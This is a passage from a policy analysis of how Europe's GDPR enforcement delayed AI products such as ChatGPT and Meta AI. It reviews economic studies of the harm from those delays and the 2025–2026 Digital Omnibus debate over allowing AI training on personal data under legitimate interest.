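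So it is unclear whether beginners gained or lost. For developers as a whole, the estimates range from no clear effect to a loss of about 6%. These estimates cover only public projects, many of them run by volunteers, so they may not apply to office work or programming inside companies.

Many Italians probably got around the suspension. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Google searches for VPNs, services that make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If these people kept using ChatGPT, the studies understate the effect of losing it completely. To address this, Bonabi and colleagues looked at the first week alone, when they assumed few people had a VPN yet, and found similar effects. That assumption is doubtful because the jump came within days. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers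 had released less software partly because they were busy finding a way around the block.

### What investors and analysts lost

The largest estimate comes from share prices. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, rated companies by how many of their workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up. They then compared Italian companies with other European companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry. During the suspension, the more exposed Italian companies underperformed by around 9%. The effect was largest for smaller and newer companies.

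The 9% loss in stock market value describes how some companies did relative to others. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the Italian market as a whole. The loss is also far too large to represent a month of lost work, since a company worth fifteen times its annual profit would lose only about half a percent of its value if it earned nothing for a month.

The exposed companies' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Investors may have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI, or something unrelated to ChatGPT may have been hurting these companies. To try to rule out the second explanation, Bertomeu and colleagues checked whether the same companies' shares had also done badly after an earlier piece of bad news about Italy's government debt. They had not, but one such test cannot rule out everything else that happened that April.

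The journal version, published two years later, concentrates on financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the suspension than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares widened. This is better evidence of harm, because only the analysts in Italy had lost ChatGPT.

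### Losing a tool and getting one late

Some of the effects that the studies measured in Italy, such as the search for a VPN, came from suddenly losing ChatGPT after four months of use. The late launches of Bard and Meta AI caused no such disruption, because Europeans had not yet come to rely on either product.

In another respect, the Italian studies may understate the harm from a long delay. People need time to learn what a new tool is good for, and companies need longer to reorganise work around it. A short suspension so soon after ChatGPT's release could not show what people lose when a product arrives eighteen months late. Models are also far more capable now than in 2023, so losing or waiting for a leading one would probably do more harm today.

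The harm from a delay depends largely on what else people can use. Italians had few alternatives in April 2023. Claude and Bard were not yet available in Europe, as Bonabi and colleagues point out, although Kreitmeir and Raschky mistakenly wrote in their second paper that both were still accessible in Italy. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completed lines of code, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it did not, so few developers seem to have switched to it.

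Europeans were in a much better position when Meta held back its assistant in June 2024, because they had ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini (formerly Bard). They lost what Meta AI would have added to these, mainly a free assistant inside apps they already used. That convenience has some value, since Meta counted more than 700 million monthly users of the assistant by March 2025. But someone who wanted help with a letter or code could get it elsewhere, and probably lost little.

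Alternatives to a delayed product help less if many companies hold back products at once, or if the delayed product is much better than the rest. GovAI's findings suggest that such cases have been rare in Europe.

### The GDPR as a whole

Economists have studied the GDPR itself more than the AI pauses, and much of their research finds harms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019, and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. It estimated that the law would, in the long run, reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third.

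Investment also suffered, at least at first. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that young technology companies in the EU closed fewer financing deals and raised less money than American ones after the law took effect in 2018.

Established companies cut back on data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. It found that EU companies came to store 26% less data than comparable American ones and did 15% less computing, as if data had become 20% more expensive. Not all of this is a loss, because the GDPR is meant to stop companies from keeping more personal data than they need.

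Other studies found little harm, or signs that people used their new rights. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2022) found no significant effect on how much new content European websites published, although the law made it harder to earn money from tracking visitors. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) found that online travel companies could track about 12.5% fewer consumers, which suggests that people were opting out. Advertisers valued the remaining consumers more highly, which made up for part of the lost revenue.

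The losses found in the app and investment studies can't simply be attributed to the AI pauses. The studies end years before ChatGPT appeared, and they measure the effects of duties that apply to every company, such as keeping records, answering requests for data and asking for consent. Companies would have had those duties even if the DPC had never questioned Google or Meta. Small app developers, who struggled most with such duties, are also very different from the companies whose AI products the authorities delayed. To isolate the losses caused by the pauses, economists would have to compare places that have the same law but enforce it differently. The EU and the UK come close, but so far researchers have compared only how many releases arrived late there, not what people lost by waiting.

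## Whether looser rules would do better

Most critics of the delays want the law to state plainly that companies may train AI on personal data without asking for consent. Few want to abolish the GDPR. They assume that unclear rules cause the delays, that a clear permission would end them, and that Europeans would lose little protection. In October 2026 the EU's governments agreed on a version of this change, so the argument can now be tested against an actual proposal.

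### What the critics asked for

Meta organised an open letter in September 2024, three months after it paused its training. Mark Zuckerberg, the heads of Spotify, Ericsson and SAP, and several AI researchers signed it. They complained that regulators' decisions had become "fragmented and unpredictable". Authorities in different countries disagreed about the same law, and interventions like the one against Meta left companies unsure which data they could use. The signatories asked for quicker, clearer and more consistent decisions, which authorities could have given them without a new law. The DPC had asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models two weeks before the letter appeared.

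Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, criticized the GDPR more broadly in his report on European competitiveness that same month. He wrote that member states applied the law inconsistently, and that its limits on storing and processing data made it harder to assemble large data sets for training AI. A year later he called for a radical simplification of the GDPR and said it had made data about 20% more expensive for EU companies than for American ones. Demirer and colleagues found the same figure in their study of cloud computing. But that is the cost of the whole law to ordinary companies, and a new rule on AI training would remove only a small part of it.

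The US government complains about much more than data protection. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that smaller companies faced endless compliance costs under the GDPR and that some had blocked European users. The US Trade Representative has listed the GDPR among foreign barriers to digital trade, and American technology trade groups agree. But American officials have directed most of their threats at other measures, mainly the Digital Markets Act, national taxes on digital companies, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. Relaxing the GDPR would not settle those disputes, and it would not have brought Apple Intelligence features to the EU any sooner if Apple was right to blame the Digital Markets Act.

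European industry also has a mix of complaints. In *Digital omnibus* (2026), the Brussels trade group DIGITALEUROPE complained of overlapping data laws, too many portals for reporting security incidents, and uncertainty about pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Only some of these complaints relate to delayed AI products.

### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, in November 2025. Under its Article 88c, processing personal data to develop or operate AI "may be pursued for legitimate interests" where appropriate, unless people's rights outweigh those interests. Companies would have had to limit the data they used, tell people more about it, and let anyone object without giving a reason. Bitkom, a German industry association, called the article an important step towards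 a clear legal basis in its *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026).

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. This change could have mattered more to AI companies than Article 88c, because the GDPR does not apply to data that is not personal. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' use of data, opposed the new definition in a joint opinion in February 2026. The member states also opposed it, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and it was dropped.

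The governments disagreed about Article 88c. Czechia told the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, that it generally supported the article. In comments collected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected that the GDPR was meant to treat all technologies alike. In April, Cyprus, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, deleted the article.

Cyprus gave its reasons in a note to the other governments, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It said the article would add no legal certainty, because data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI companies could rely on legitimate interest. Several governments also feared that singling out one legal ground would weaken companies' responsibility to work out which ground suited their case, and they doubted that companies could honour an unconditional right to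 object, given how AI models work.

The title of Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* was misleading in two ways. Without the article, companies could still have relied on legitimate interest, as before. The deletion also wasn't definitive. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that a draft of 21 May again suggested AI companies might rely on that ground. This language was apparently only in the recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding by themselves. Denmark still complained, in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), that it saw little real simplification for AI.

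Ireland took over the presidency in July and restored the article as Article 88bis. Its September draft, published in noyb's *AI* (2026), went further than the Commission's version in one respect. It removed the Commission's safeguards on children, transparency, the right to object and the amount of data, according to the teachers' unions' statement *Students are not for Data Mining* (ETUCE, 2026). In early October the negotiators restored a right to object, but only the ordinary, conditional one. The Council adopted its position on 21 October.

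noyb points out that the ordinary right to object applies to any use of data on the ground of legitimate interest, whether or not the new article mentions it. That is correct. On this point the governments' text gives people less than the Commission's would have.

### How Germany voted

noyb wrote that the Council approved the change "with the support of Germany". But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany voted against the Council's position, together with Austria and Estonia. The two accounts are compatible, because the governments voted on a whole package and Germany disliked other parts of it. It wanted the Commission to assess the effects first, and it objected to rules on how soon a website may ask again about cookies. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) adds that Germany thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly.

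Germany wanted looser data protection rules than the other states did. The German government's *German Proposal for simplification of the GDPR* (2025) asked for a clarification that consent does not take precedence over other legal grounds. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Germany pressed harder for changes than any other state, and held up a vote to propose exempting some companies, non-profits and individuals from the GDPR altogether. So noyb is right about what Germany wanted for AI, but its wording wrongly suggests that Germany voted for the package. Estonia had opposed the AI article itself.

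### Meta's training under the new article

If Article 88bis had been law in June 2024, Meta would not have had to argue that a company could rely on legitimate interest to train AI at all. It would still have had to show that its interest outweighed people's rights. KIberblick explains that the article keeps this test because it refers to the existing legitimate-interest ground. The DPC could also still have objected that Meta's notices were inadequate and its form too hard to use.

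The article might have shortened the wait for the EDPB's opinion, because the authorities would have had one fewer question to settle. They would still have disagreed about whether a finished model contains personal data and what to do with an unlawfully trained model. A pause of a few months, like the one in the UK, seems more realistic than no pause.

A separate change to the rules on special category data would have made more difference. On a literal reading of the current case law, a single item like the old post about Jonas's epilepsy could rule out the whole collection. The Council would allow sensitive data in a training set if the company collected it only incidentally. If Meta found the sentence about Jonas, it would have to delete it or, if it could not, keep the information out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

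This would largely settle, in Meta's favour, the point on which the courts in Cologne and Schleswig-Holstein leaned in opposite directions. Meta would have a clear duty to delete, but this would help Jonas only if Meta noticed the post. The change would also create new disputes. A company that collects billions of public posts knows that many will mention illnesses, so a regulator might deny that the company collected those posts incidentally. It is also hard to see how Meta could keep the information from third parties once it had let them download the model.

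The governments also considered what people type into chatbots, which often includes their health problems. Under the May draft, companies could not have used the exception for data collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

### Whether a clear permission would end the delays

Meta's pause is the critics' best example, because the authorities spent months agreeing on what the law required. The other cases fit their argument less well. Article 88bis would not have provided the impact assessment that Bard lacked or an earlier opt-out for Grok. It would have weakened the Garante's objection to OpenAI's legal ground, but not its other objections to ChatGPT. So it probably would not have prevented any of these interventions.

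The UK had fewer delays than the EU under an almost identical law, which also suggests that the law's wording is not the main problem. Delays had become rare in the EU too by early 2026, before anyone had changed the GDPR. Critics can reply that this followed the EDPB's opinion, so clarity did help. But regulators provided that clarity, so companies didn't have to wait for a new law and no one lost the right to object.

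Some supporters of reform share this doubt. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) warned that changing the text would achieve too little without changes to enforcement, and criticised the May draft for leaving more of the reform to the EDPB. A small amendment in Cyprus's April draft came closer to the open letter's request. It would have told national authorities not to issue their own guidelines on matters the EDPB had already covered. That would have reduced fragmentation without changing what companies may do with people's data.

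Legal commentators mostly expect little from the AI article. *Digital Omnibus (2026)*, a commentary on the original proposal, found that the article had limited practical value because companies can already invoke legitimate interest and regulators must still judge each case. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* reached a similar conclusion about Article 88c. White reports that Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, went further, arguing that the Commission's changes on AI training would create more problems than they solved.

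The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research centre in Brussels, takes the opposite view and argues that writing legitimate interest into the law as a ground for AI training would remove real uncertainty. Courts could still reject that ground because the EDPB's opinion does not bind them, whereas an article of the GDPR would. A company about to spend heavily on training has good reason to want that assurance. But when companies relying on legitimate interest have had to stop, it has seldom been because a regulator rejected the ground in principle. The problems have been with notices, objection forms and safeguards, which an authority could still question under the new article.

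### What Europeans would give up

noyb sees the change very differently from the lawyers. Schrems called it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". In noyb's reading, the law would automatically assume that an AI company's interest outweighs people's rights. The company could then use almost anything it had collected, including decades-old posts and data about people who had never been its customers.

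That reading is hard to reconcile with the test the article keeps. Rudl also says that the existing legal ground and the right to object still apply. Meta already trains on old posts and on posts about people without accounts, so the new article would confirm an existing practice.

Still, the article could matter in close cases. ETUCE fears that regulators and judges would presume that AI training is valuable to society and give people's rights less weight. The Cologne court in effect did this once already when it ruled for Meta, relying partly on the EU's ambitions for AI as stated in the AI Act. A provision in the GDPR itself would give the next court a stronger reason to do the same.

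Private messages may be the most important close case. Article 88bis would give a company an answer to the DPC's objection to training on messages that AI agents read. The company could argue that lawmakers had approved AI training in general. The DPC should win that argument, because the senders have no chance to object, but under current law it hardly needs to have the argument at all.

Some people whose work the change is meant to simplify oppose it. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reported on a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64% of whom opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry in one country. The question also made the proposal sound newer than it is, since companies can already do this in some cases.

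### Who would gain

noyb also argues that the change would mostly help American companies, because few European ones have as much data or money. Permission to train on social media posts is certainly worth most to a company that owns a social network. But noyb has argued elsewhere that OpenAI and Mistral build better models than Meta without such posts. If so, Meta's stock of posts is not much of an advantage, and a new permission to use it would not do much to hold back European rivals.

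Smaller companies might benefit more from certainty. Meta could afford lawyers and wait out an eleven-month pause, while a start-up that scrapes the web for training data might not survive the legal bills or the delay. But the start-up would still have to carry out and document the same case-by-case test, which probably accounts for most of its legal costs.

The European Parliament has not settled on a position, and its two lead negotiators disagree. Aura Salla, a conservative who was Meta's head of EU affairs before she entered Parliament, says that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. But she shares some of noyb's worry about who would profit. According to Ströbele Romero, Salla wants to bring European data into the trade talks with the United States, so that American companies would at least have to pay for it. Marina Kaljurand, a social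 democrat, does not believe that weakening data protection would make Europe more competitive, and she rules out any compromise on data protection.

In June, two Parliament committees published a draft report that largely kept the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members have since proposed more than 1,500 amendments to the draft. Parliament can't begin negotiating a final text with the Council until it settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.
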